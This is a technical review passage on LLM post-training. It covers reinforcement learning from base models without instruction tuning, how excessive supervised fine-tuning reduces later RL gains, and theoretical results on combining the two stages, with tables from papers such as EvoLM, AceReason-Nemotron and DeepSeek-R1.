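This isn't a controlled experiment. The first RL stage of R1 also rewarded the model for reasoning in one language, which slightly lowered coding performance in a separate test on a smaller model. The two runs may also have differed in length. But these differences are unlikely to explain such large gains in instruction following, especially since the gains appeared before RL began.

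We can learn very little about small SFT stages from the final column, because R1's training also included a large one. DeepSeek used a few thousand demonstrations to start the first round of RL. After that round, it fine-tuned the base model again on about 800,000 demonstrations, 600,000 of them for reasoning, and then ran RL a second time with both rules and reward models.

### Weaker base models

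DeepSeek's attempts with smaller models show that the success of RL depends heavily on the base model. Early in the project, the team tried RL on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both became repetitive as their answers got longer.

Model size can't be the only factor in whether RL from a base model works, although Guo and colleagues conclude that the model must be large enough. They also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, Alibaba's base model for mathematics, with RL, and it reached 22.3% on AIME 2024. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version scored 7.9%. A small model that has seen enough mathematics can evidently produce enough correct solutions to learn from.

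Even where RL works on a smaller model, demonstrations may work better. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B with more than 10,000 RL updates and reached 47.0% on AIME. SFT alone on the 800,000 demonstrations brought the same base model to 72.6%. Those demonstrations came from a much stronger model, so the comparison doesn't show that SFT is better in general. But a developer who can get good solutions from a stronger model has little reason to make a small model discover them through RL.

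*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* is a more controlled study, because the researchers pretrained their own 1-billion-parameter model and knew what text it had seen. They saved checkpoints while pretraining it on 50 billion tokens. They then ran RL alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by RL from each checkpoint, using the same questions.

On GSM8K, RL raised the accuracy of a checkpoint pretrained on 4 billion tokens from about 2% to 18%. From around 10 billion tokens of pretraining onwards, RL alone did better than SFT alone and about as well as the two stages together. At a success rate of 2%, the formula above gives a 28% chance of at least one success in a group of 16, so learning is plausible even at the 4-billion-token checkpoint.

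On the harder MATH benchmark, however, RL alone improved every checkpoint by 5 to 10 points but never caught up with SFT, whether or not RL followed it. The demonstrations were evidently teaching the model something that it couldn't find often enough by sampling. The full paper, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), adds that the mix of pretraining data affected RL on harder problems more than model size did.

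RL was also unreliable on the earliest checkpoints. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some random seeds gave large gains and others none, even though the reward on the training questions rose almost identically. The GSM8K results for these checkpoints, including the 18%, come from the best of four seeds, so a single run would probably score lower. To tell whether a cold start has succeeded, a developer would need to check accuracy on held-out questions as well as the training reward.

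### From correct answers to preferred ones

Most requests to an assistant have no answer key, so skipping SFT is more useful if it also works with a reward model. A reward model's scores are continuous, so they almost always differ within a group of answers. A base model can therefore get a training signal even when none of its answers is good, as long as the reward model scores the better ones higher.

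Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, tested this on the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used 7,500 prompts from real conversations, without example answers, and an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. They gave each model a fixed prefix with instructions to write out its reasoning before replying. The reward model scored only the reply, but GRPO trained both the reasoning and the reply.

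For comparison, they gave other copies of the base models a warm start with SFT on answers to 6,000 different prompts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote these answers, along with a simulated reasoning process. The chat score below averages three benchmarks and can be negative because one of them, WildBench, runs from −100 to 100. The overall score averages seven benchmarks, including the three for chat.

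| Training | Llama, chat | Llama, overall | Qwen, chat | Qwen, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | −28.7 | 1.4 | −20.8 | 10.6 |
| RL only | 15.6 | 28.7 | 29.0 | 36.4 |
| SFT only | 11.5 | 31.2 | 18.8 | 33.0 |
| SFT, then RL | 35.4 | 42.1 | 34.7 | 40.2 |
| Official instruct model | 10.1 | 30.8 | 23.1 | 35.0 |

Trained without any demonstrations, both models beat their official instruction-tuned versions on chat by more than 5 points. According to Bhaskar and colleagues, the official Llama model went through several stages of post-training on more than 25 million examples.

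Part of the advantage comes from reasoning before the reply, which the official models didn't do. When Bhaskar and colleagues ran ordinary RL from the base models without the reasoning step, the chat scores were 9.8 for Llama and 23.5 for Qwen. These scores almost match those of the developers' official versions, even though the training used only 7,500 prompts and no SFT.

On the wider set of tests, however, Llama trained only with RL scored 2 points below the official model. On a corrected version of the MMLU knowledge test, it scored 56.2 against the official model's 70.0. Both RL-only models also did worse than the official versions on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions (18.0 for each, against 23.8 and 28.2). Chat benchmarks measure much the same thing as the reward model, which is the answer a judge would prefer, so this method should do best on them.

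Besides the 7,500 prompts, the method also relies on the preference judgements used to train the reward model. A developer without a suitable reward model would have to collect such judgements. Bhaskar and colleagues found that a strong reward model was instrumental to their results.

A reward model is also easier to exploit than an answer key. When DeepSeek trained with its helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on competitive programming fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in R1's second RL stage. This problem could be especially bad for a base model, because its early answers may be very different from those the reward model was trained on.

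Six thousand demonstrations raised the Llama model's chat score after RL by about 20 points, but raised Qwen's by only about 6. Since Gemini wrote the answers, some of the gain may come from imitating a stronger model rather than from solving the cold-start problem. That would apply to both models, though, so it doesn't explain why Llama gained so much more.

### Instruction data hidden in pretraining

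A likely reason is that Qwen's base models had already been through something like SFT. Liu and colleagues gave several base models 500 questions from MATH and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response tried to answer the question or just continued the text. They tested each model with two prompt templates and with the question alone.

The Qwen2.5 models always answered when given only the question. Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with a template that described a conversation between a user and an assistant. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often without a template, and Liu and colleagues call it a "nearly pure" base model.

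Templates actually made the specialised Qwen models worse. These are average scores on five mathematics benchmarks, before any RL:

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Four worked examples, then the question | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| Qwen's own chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek's R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |

A model that had only learned to continue documents should do better with worked examples in the prompt. Alibaba has said that it used question-and-answer data from chat models when pretraining Qwen2.5-Math, and Liu and colleagues suspect that each question and its answer were joined into one piece of text. If so, the pretraining objective already contained the SFT objective. For a question $q$ and an answer $o$,

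$$\log p(q,o)=\log p(q)+\log p(o\mid q)$$

The second term is the log-probability that SFT maximises. Training on the joined text is therefore the same as instruction tuning, except that it also teaches the model to predict questions.

A template that lowers the base model's score can make RL without SFT look more powerful than it is. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with each template, and given suitable questions all the versions reached around 40%. That is about 32 points above the 7.9% the model scores with the R1 template before RL, but only about 7 points above the 33.1% it scores with the question alone. Most of the apparent gain came from recovering an ability that the R1 template had suppressed.

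Results on Llama support the same explanation. RL only slightly improved the base Llama-3.2-3B model's performance in mathematics. Liu and colleagues also applied RL to an existing version with extra pretraining on mathematical text, and to one they made by further pretraining that version on joined questions and answers. RL worked much better on both. The extra text taught mathematics as well as the question-and-answer form, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

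The confound is weaker for R1-Zero. DeepSeek says it pretrained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data. It acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but the low answering rate suggests these answers hadn't turned the model into an assistant. The template produced much of the assistant-like behaviour, just as a short prompt did for the untuned models in Lin and colleagues' URIAL experiments.

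Even the 1-billion-parameter model in *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* is not a clean test of whether RL can start without instruction data. Its pretraining mix included text from FLAN, a collection of tasks rewritten as instructions, and 20% of the mix was mathematical. A cleaner test would pretrain two copies of a model on the same subject matter, one on text that pairs questions with their answers and one on text that doesn't, and then run RL on both.

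In experiments by Bhaskar and colleagues, Llama was 13 points behind Qwen on chat after RL alone, but slightly ahead when both models were first fine-tuned on 6,000 demonstrations. The loss of Qwen's lead after SFT suggests that Qwen was not simply the better model, and that the demonstrations gave Llama much of what Qwen had already learned in pretraining. A developer starting from a Llama-like base should therefore expect to need demonstrations.

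## Can too much instruction tuning harm the stage that follows?

Too much SFT can reduce how much a model gains from RL, and sometimes the final model is worse than it would have been with less SFT. The clearest harm comes from training many times on the same demonstrations. Adding new demonstrations usually leaves the final model no worse, and often slightly better, even though RL then adds less. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and logic puzzles with verifiable rewards, so it applies less directly to preference optimisation.

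### Demonstrations, passes and distance

"Too much SFT" can mean many distinct demonstrations, many passes over them, or a large change from the base model. Training once on 100,000 demonstrations takes as many updates as training twice on 50,000, but the second pass over the smaller set repeats every answer, and the model can start to memorise them.

How far a model moves depends on the learning rate and the source of the demonstrations, as well as the amount of data. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that SFT typically needed a high learning rate to do well on the target task, which often caused severe forgetting elsewhere. A lower rate caused less forgetting, but the model didn't reach the same target score even with more passes over the data. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base,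 which is from the same family as Qwen3-32B.

SFT has done harm only if it lowers the final score after RL, and a smaller gain from RL doesn't show that. A model that RL takes from 60% to 70% gains less than one it takes from 40% to 65%, but it is still the better model.

### Thirty-two passes over the same data

*EvoLM* varied the number of passes and the number of demonstrations separately, using a 1-billion-parameter model with extra pretraining on mathematical text. Some runs made 1 to 32 passes over 100,000 demonstrations, and others made one pass over 50,000 to 400,000. Every model then went through the same PPO training on 100,000 other problems, with a reward for correct answers.

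Accuracy in mathematics rose with more passes over the demonstrations and levelled off at about 8 passes. Accuracy on code, logic, tables and common-sense questions peaked at 2 to 4 passes and then fell. Mathematics accuracy also kept rising as the number of distinct demonstrations grew to 400,000, while the other scores fluctuated and sometimes fell.

RL added less as the number of demonstrations, or of passes over them, grew. *EvoLM* suggests that a model that has memorised its demonstrations has little room left to improve through RL. That explanation fits the runs with repeated passes better than the single-pass runs, in which the model saw each demonstration only once. In the single-pass runs, RL may have added less simply because SFT had already taught some of what RL would have.

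A later experiment shows actual harm. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, trained the 4-billion-parameter EvoLM model on mathematics and applied the same GRPO training to two checkpoints, one saved after 2 passes and the other after 32. These are average scores on five mathematics benchmarks and on three tests of science and general knowledge:

| | 2 passes | 32 passes |
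|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, after SFT | 10.8 | 11.8 |
| Mathematics, after RL | 20.0 | 17.5 |
| Other subjects, after SFT | 7.4 | 8.3 |
| Other subjects, after RL | 14.1 | 12.2 |

A developer who chose the better SFT model would end up with the worse final one. The paper calls this a loss of plasticity, meaning the SFT model has become less able to improve through later RL. The test was deliberately extreme, with no weight decay and a learning rate that never fell. It doesn't show where between 2 and 32 passes the harm begins.

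The effect was less consistent when the same team trained Qwen3-8B to use tools in simulated customer service. After RL, the heavily trained model scored lower than the moderately trained one on retail tasks (70.3 against 78.3) but higher on airline tasks (19.9 against 16.1). The paper's text, however, describes it as behind on both.

Harm can also appear after fewer passes. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with SFT and GRPO and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct's SFT score kept improving for up to 4 passes, but its post-RL score stopped improving after 2. With Qwen3-4B-Base, more SFT passes lowered the post-RL score, even though SFT alone had raised accuracy well above the base model's.

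Two of the three models had already been through instruction tuning. The extra SFT taught them to write long worked solutions, so their results are weak evidence of how many demonstrations a base model needs to follow instructions.

For the same number of updates, two passes over half the data usually beat one pass over all of it, both before and after RL. With heavier repetition, the advantage could reverse after RL. In one comparison using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model trained without repetition scored 5 points lower on MATH-500 before RL but 5.9 points higher after it.

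These results suggest that repetition can replace new demonstrations only up to a point. This matters to a developer who has only a few thousand demonstrations and might train for more passes to compensate. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, trained InstructGPT's SFT model for 16 passes. The results don't show where that point is for a very small set, because 16 passes over 1,000 demonstrations involve far fewer updates than one pass over *EvoLM*'s 100,000.

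### From memorised answers to a weak signal

The SFT loss is lowest when the model gives every token of a demonstration a probability of 1. A model can't do that for text it hasn't seen, because several words could reasonably come next, but it can memorise an answer that it sees 32 times.

In *When RL Fails after SFT*, the training loss fell from 0.111 after 2 passes to 0.002 after 32. If these are averages per token, the typical probability of a demonstrated token rose from about 89% to 99.8%. The chance of reproducing a 200-token demonstration word for word would then rise from about one in four billion to 67%.

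The model's answers also became less varied. Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, fell from 0.184 to 0.024. On MATH-500, the heavily trained model solved slightly more problems in one attempt (15.8% against 15.2%), but fewer when it had several attempts at each (27.0% against 30.5%).

This is a problem for GRPO, which gets no signal from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong. Two invented models show how much this can matter. Both answer 30% of questions correctly, and GRPO samples eight answers per question:

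| | Varied model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate by question | 30% on every question | 96% on three in ten, 2% on the rest |
| Average accuracy | 30% | 30% |
| Questions solved at least once in eight attempts | 94% | 40% |
| Groups with both right and wrong answers | 94% | 19% |

An accuracy test can't tell these models apart, but the varied one gives RL about five times as many useful groups.

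The heavily trained model also had much larger gradients during RL than the moderately trained model, yet its weights moved less and its reward improved less. The paper links this to a small number of weights that SFT had pushed very far from their original values. It argues that the model had reached a region where small changes in the weights have large effects.

The narrow outputs may also contribute in a simpler way. A token the model was almost certain to produce has almost no gradient, so most of the update comes from rare, surprising tokens. These updates could be large but inconsistent, and mostly cancel out over many steps. We can't tell from the reported measurements how much this contributed.

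### Why the best SFT score can mislead

Accuracy after SFT only partly predicts accuracy after RL. In one set of Llama runs by Kang and colleagues, it explained 43% of the variation in post-RL accuracy.

They propose two better predictors. One is the loss on held-out demonstrations, which rises when the model overfits. The other is pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 sampled answers is correct. If a developer samples $n$ answers to a problem and $c$ of them are correct, the estimate for $k$ attempts is

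$$\mathrm{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over the problems. The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. Pass@64 is a sensible measure because RL can reinforce only what the model samples.

The next table shows the correlation between each measure's ranking of the SFT models and their ranking by score after RL. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings were identical.

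| Comparison | SFT accuracy | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, varying passes and amount of data | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Mistral, varying passes and amount of data | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Llama, varying the choice of data | 0.69 | not applicable | 0.94 |
| Mistral, varying the choice of data | 0.70 | not applicable | 0.98 |

Held-out loss can't be used to compare models trained on different kinds of data, because each model has an advantage on text like its training data. Each correlation also comes from only 10 to 17 SFT models. But the improvement is large and appears in all four comparisons.

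The choice of data also made SFT scores misleading. Training on the shortest worked solutions raised SFT accuracy faster than training on a random selection, but the final model was clearly worse. Short solutions are closer to what the model already writes, so it learns them quickly but learns little that helps with harder problems.

The LIMA and InstructGPT teams both kept training after held-out loss had begun to rise. That may have been the right choice for the SFT model, but in these experiments a rising loss was a sign that preference optimisation might go worse.

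Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT*, recommend stopping SFT when the variety of the model's answers peaks. They found that the checkpoint with the best test score had often drifted too far from the base model's distribution, which they call distributional forgetting, even before ordinary overfitting began.

Li and colleagues measure diversity by entropy and self-BLEU, the overlap between different answers from the same model. In mathematics, checkpoints with peak diversity consistently gave better results after RL. They also propose a modified SFT loss that adapts to individual tokens and short sequences, so that the model learns new patterns without losing too much of its original distribution. This loss improved results further.

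Variety in a model's answers is useful only if some of them are good, and a model that rambles also has high entropy. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, a checkpoint from early in SFT had higher entropy than the 2-pass checkpoint (0.281 against 0.184) but solved fewer problems, both in one attempt and in several (pass@k). Stopping SFT at the highest entropy would therefore favour the weaker checkpoint. For tasks with checkable answers, pass@k seems a safer guide than entropy because it counts only variety that leads to a correct answer.

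### Equal SFT scores, unequal results after RL

Accuracy after SFT can be a poor predictor of accuracy after RL, even when the amount of SFT stays the same. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared different SFT losses on the same data, about 100,000 correct logic-puzzle solutions written by Qwen3-8B. Three of the losses gave Qwen3-4B-Base the same accuracy after SFT, 32.5%, but after identical RL the three models scored 33.8%, 38.8% and 63.8%.

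Standard SFT scored 10.0% before RL and 42.5% after it, overtaking two of those three. The scores mostly differ by multiples of 1.25 points, which suggests a test of about 80 puzzles, and a gap of 4 or 9 points on so few could be noise. The 30-point spread between models that started level is much harder to attribute to noise.

The most successful loss was the team's own method, PEAR. It gives each token $y_t$ of a demonstration a weight based on the text that follows it:

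$$G_t=\gamma^{\,T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}{\pi_\beta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $\pi_\beta$ is the model that wrote the demonstration, $T$ is the length of the answer, and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. A token gets less weight if the model being trained is unlikely to continue from it as the demonstration does. The reasoning is that RL will rarely revisit such a continuation, so there is little point in teaching the model to start one. In practice, the method clips the ratios, because their product over a long answer could otherwise become extremely large or small.

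This experiment still supports doing SFT before RL, although what the model learned in SFT mattered far more than its score at the end of that stage. When Zhang and colleagues ran RL on a different collection of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 8.0% with RL alone, 49.5% after standard SFT and 59.8% after PEAR.

### Distance from the base model

Li and colleagues attribute the problem to drift from the base model, which suggests that SFT should change the model as little as possible. Good evidence suggests that limiting drift protects existing skills. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that KL divergence from the base model predicted forgetting equally well for SFT and RL. Its cleanest test used a small model that classified handwritten digits, because running many RL experiments to convergence on a large language model would have taken too much compute.

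However, staying close to the base model during SFT doesn't necessarily prepare a model for RL. When Zhang and colleagues added a KL penalty to SFT, the model drifted less but performed no better after RL than with standard SFT. PEAR changed the weights more than standard SFT did and produced a better final model. Distance from the base model seems to predict which old skills a model will lose better than it predicts how much the model can learn from RL.

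Moving an over-trained model back towards its base can still help. *When RL Fails after SFT* proposes a repair that begins by averaging the two sets of weights:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{fuse}}=\alpha\,\theta_{\mathrm{SFT}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{base}}$$

Averaging the weights from before and after SFT with $\alpha=0.5$ halves every change that SFT made. The method then finds the neurons that contribute most to over-confident tokens and restores their original weights. This repair cut the 32-pass model's average score before RL from 10.0 to 5.4, but raised its score after RL from 14.9 to 17.5. Averaging alone was enough for it to match the 2-pass model, which reached 17.0 after RL without any repair.

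The repair is useful to a developer who has only an over-trained checkpoint and its base model. A developer still planning SFT can get most of the benefit by stopping earlier. In mathematics, the 2-pass model finished slightly ahead of the repaired one, at 20.0 against 19.7.

### A case where stronger SFT led to a stronger final model

The main evidence on the other side comes from NVIDIA's *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on SFT sets ranging from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples, with answers generated by DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy in mathematics and coding improved with each increase in data. With the largest sets, it rose until about the fifth pass through the data.

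They then applied the RL recipe from an earlier project to the stronger SFT model. The earlier project had started from DeepSeek's own SFT version of the same base model.

| Test | Earlier model, after SFT | Earlier model, after RL | New model, after SFT | New model, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.5 | 69.0 | 62.0 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 39.0 | 53.6 | 48.4 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 37.6 | 51.8 | 48.8 | 57.2 |
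| LiveCodeBench v6 | 34.1 | 44.1 | 43.8 | 52.1 |

RL improved the stronger SFT model less than the weaker one on three of the four tests, as we would expect from *EvoLM*. But the stronger model still scored higher after RL on all four, so the smaller gains weren't a sign of harm.

A closer comparison used two of the team's own SFT models, one trained on the largest set and one on a smaller set. The first led by 6.6 points on AIME 2024 before RL and by 1.6 points after RL in mathematics. The team estimates a standard deviation of about 0.7 points for each AIME 2024 score, so random variation could explain some of the remaining lead.

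This result supports the claim that gains from better SFT can persist in the final model. It also supports using a smaller SFT stage, because RL removed about three quarters of the advantage from the additional demonstrations.

### Can data diversity or longer RL explain the disagreement?

Repetition in the SFT data is a better explanation for the difference in results. The NVIDIA team expanded its data by adding new problems and then new solutions to existing problems, while the clearest harm elsewhere came from repeating identical answers. The data's subject matter can't explain the difference, because Kang and colleagues used NVIDIA's published SFT data for their Mistral and Qwen runs.

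The largest NVIDIA set had 383,000 prompts and 2.2 million answers, or nearly six answers per prompt. Over five passes, the model trained on each prompt almost 30 times on average, close to the 32 passes that did harm in *When RL Fails after SFT*. But many of the problems had several solutions, so the model couldn't reduce its loss as far by memorising just one. This probably kept its answers more varied. A direct test would compare 30 passes over one solution per problem with five passes over six solutions per problem.

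The length of RL explains another part of the disagreement, because more RL gives a weaker SFT model time to catch up with a stronger one. This fits the shrinking gap in the NVIDIA experiment, but it doesn't explain why the weaker model would overtake the stronger one.

The limit on answer length may matter more. NVIDIA's RL began with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, and accuracy fell before recovering to roughly its starting level. The large gains came later, with limits of 16,000 and 24,000. Kang and colleagues used a limit of 8,000 tokens throughout, so their strongest SFT models may have had less chance to benefit from RL. But they also applied that limit during SFT and testing, so their runs aren't equivalent to NVIDIA's first stage.

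Sampling temperature could also account for some of the harm. Temperature controls how evenly a model samples from the possible tokens. The NVIDIA team tried three temperatures in RL, and scores on AIME 2024 were 64.6 at a temperature of 0.6, 67.6 at 0.85 and 65.3 at 1.0. They recommend a temperature that keeps entropy near 0.3. Kang and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 for every model.

An over-trained model might need a higher temperature. If a token with a probability of 99.8% had only one alternative, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would lower its probability to about 96% and make the alternative about 20 times as likely. But a higher temperature affects every token, including digits that the model needs to get right. It would be worth tuning the temperature separately for each SFT checkpoint before concluding that one has lost its plasticity.

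### How much carries over to preference learning?

The main experiments described here rewarded answers that a program could check. Zhang and colleagues extended PEAR to instruction following, where it raised a small Qwen model's IFEval score after RL from 37% to 58%, but a program can also check whether a model followed IFEval's instructions. They leave learned reward models to future work, and Kang and colleagues list DPO among the methods still to study.

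Online RL with a reward model should have some of the same problem. Similar answers still produce a training signal because their scores differ slightly, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Two nearly identical answers that score 0.51 and 0.52 therefore get advantages of −1 and 1, the same as two answers that score 0 and 1. When an over-trained model writes eight versions of the same reply, training may amplify small errors in the reward model.

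DPO on stored pairs doesn't depend on the model's samples during training, so it avoids this problem, but an over-confident SFT model can still be a bad reference model. Suppose the preferred answer differs from the model's usual one at three words, and moderate SFT gives each of the three a probability of 1%. With a beta of 0.1, the preferred answer needs a reward advantage of about 1.4 to become as likely as the usual one. If over-training cuts each probability to 0.01%, the required advantage rises to about 2.8. The judge would then have to favour the preferred answer 94% of the time, up from 80%.

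Too much instruction tuning could also make preference data less informative. Many developers sample the answers for their preference pairs from the SFT model, and if those answers are almost the same, a labeller's comparison provides little information.

The limited evidence from preference training shows more clearly that extra instruction tuning is wasteful than that it is harmful. In Raghavendra and colleagues' budget sweep, thousands of extra demonstrations before DPO brought little benefit, with no sign of collapse. Feng and Yang's GPT-2 classifier did about as well with 9 passes of SFT before DPO as with 3, but it had only two possible outputs, so it had no variety of answers to lose. Neither study tested many passes of SFT followed by DPO on open-ended text.

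Meta raised the same concern about SFT constraining later RL in its account of Llama 4, so the worry isn't confined to small experiments. For a general assistant, a reasonable precaution is to use varied demonstrations, limit SFT to a few passes, and keep several checkpoints. The developer could then sample, for example, 64 answers per prompt from each checkpoint and compare both the best and the average reward-model scores. The best score would be a rough equivalent of pass@64 for tasks without a correct answer, though the developer would still need to test whether it predicts results after preference training.

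## Can the two stages be trained independently, side by side or as one?

Developers can train the two stages in parallel and merge the results, or combine them in a single loss. In some tests, these methods work as well as the usual sequence, or better. But they all use demonstrations, even without a separate SFT stage, so they don't show that a model can do without instruction data.

### What the non-decoupling theorem proves

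Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training* that SFT and RL cannot be separated, because whichever comes second undoes some of what the first achieved. Their first theorem shows that RL after SFT, the usual order, raises the SFT loss.

The proof assumes that SFT has fitted its data perfectly. The SFT model $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ then gives each answer exactly the probability it has in $p_{\mathcal{D}}$, the distribution the demonstrations came from. The proof also assumes that the RL model $\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, with the SFT model as the reference. Taking the negative logarithm of the closed-form solution gives

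$$-\log\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)=-\log\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}+\log Z(x)$$

Averaged over the demonstrations, the left side is the SFT loss after RL, and the first term on the right is the SFT loss before it. The other two terms are the increase:

$$C=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log Z(x)-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\mathcal{D}}}[r(x,y)]\Big]$$

$Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the SFT model's answers. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of that average is at least the average of $r/\beta$, so $C$ cannot be negative. $C$ is zero only if, for each prompt, all the answers the SFT model might give earn the same reward.

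We can also write $C$ in a more revealing way. Since $p_{\mathcal{D}}$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ are the same distribution, averaging over demonstrations is the same as averaging over the SFT model's answers, and therefore

$$C=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}\right]=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{RL}})\big]$$

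A perfectly fitted model already has the lowest possible SFT loss, so any change to its answers would raise the loss, even one that improved them. The increase after RL is exactly the average KL divergence from the SFT policy to the RL policy, which measures how far RL moved the model.

Suppose 80% of the demonstrations for a prompt give a good answer and 20% give a flawed one. The reward is 1 for the good answer and 0 for the flawed one, and beta is 0.5.

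| | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the good answer | 80% | 96.7% |
| Probability of the flawed answer | 20% | 3.3% |
| Average reward | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| SFT loss | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The SFT loss rises by 0.21 because the model reproduces the flawed demonstrations less often, which users would consider an improvement.

The theorem also assumes that the SFT model fits its training data perfectly. If every demonstration gave the good answer but the SFT model gave it only 60% of the time, the same RL would raise that to 92% and cut the SFT loss from 0.51 to 0.09. A short SFT stage often leaves the model imperfectly fitted, so we can't use the theorem to predict whether RL would raise or lower its loss.

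Niu and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen3-0.6B to judge whether English sentences are grammatical, using a dataset of 10,657 labelled sentences. After two passes of SFT, they ran GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct label and −1 for anything else. The SFT loss on test data jumped when GRPO began and ended above the base model's.

Part of that jump may come from formatting. Niu and colleagues note that the RL reward required a strict label format, and that SFT models can write the label slightly differently. A change of format would raise the SFT loss even if every grammar judgement stayed the same.

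### SFT after RL

The companion theorem covers the opposite order and concludes that SFT after RL lowers the reward. Here $J(\pi)$ is the average reward a policy earns. The proof relies on this condition for every policy $\pi$ in a region around the RL policy:

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi_{\mathrm{RL}})-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{RL}})\big],\qquad \lambda>0$$

The condition means that reward falls as the policy moves away from the RL policy in any direction. Niu and colleagues also assume that SFT moves the policy by a KL divergence of at least $a$, so the reward must fall by at least $a\lambda$. The conclusion follows, but the condition on reward is already very close to it.

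The condition also fails for the kind of RL in the first theorem. KL-penalised RL balances reward against closeness to the reference model, so a slightly lower beta would give a nearby policy with a higher average reward, which the condition rules out.

The same paper has a weaker but more useful result. If rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, and SFT moves the policy by an average KL divergence of at most $B$, the average reward can rise by at most $R\sqrt{2B}$, and the same argument limits how far it can fall. With rewards of 1 and −1 and a KL divergence of 0.02, the average reward can change by at most 0.2, or 10 percentage points of accuracy. SFT after RL can therefore lower the reward only by a limited amount if it keeps the KL divergence small.

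In the experiment, the base model judged 69.5% of sentences correctly, and the model trained with RL and then SFT judged 67.2% correctly. The drop is small, and Niu and colleagues sampled only one answer per prompt. If the test set had 1,000 sentences, each score would have a standard error of about 1.5 points from the choice of sentences alone.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order either. The final model did worse than the base model, so SFT on this data may lower accuracy whether or not RL comes first. Comparing the final model with one trained only with SFT would test this.

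Niu and colleagues conclude that developers should treat SFT and RL as one optimisation problem. The first theorem gives little reason to do so, because developers rarely care whether the final model still has a low SFT loss. They care about the quality of its answers, which RL can improve while raising that loss.

### Forgetting between the stages

A stronger case for joint training is that the second stage may erase something the developer wanted to keep. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* that this happens because each stage optimises its own loss and ignores the other. They don't expect DPO's penalty to prevent this forgetting, because the preference data differs from the SFT data.

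For example, suppose a model has one weight $w$, a DPO loss of $(w-1)^2$ and an SFT loss of $(w+1)^2$. The average of the two losses is lowest at $w=0$, where it is 1. If DPO runs first and SFT then runs to convergence, training ends at $w=-1$, where the average is 2. Training each stage for longer doesn't close that gap, but stopping SFT halfway, at $w=0$, would.

Fernando and colleagues prove a version of this for DPO followed by SFT, in a simplified model that chooses answers from fixed features. They show that for some datasets the gap never closes, whatever weight the developer gives each loss. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary datasets behave this way. It also assumes the reverse of the usual order, though developers do use that order when they fine-tune an already aligned model on new data.

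The obvious remedy is to minimise a weighted sum of the two losses, $\lambda f_{\mathrm{DPO}}+(1-\lambda)f_{\mathrm{SFT}}$. This takes more memory and time, because every update has to process both kinds of data. Fernando and colleagues propose two cheaper algorithms:

- ALRIGHT makes one DPO update with probability $\lambda$ and one SFT update otherwise. On average this optimises the weighted sum, and in the simplified model it converges to the best compromise.
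- MAXRIGHT checks which loss is further from the best value it could reach, after weighting, and updates that one. The developer has to estimate both best values first by training on each loss separately. To save memory, it can compare the two losses only once every several steps.

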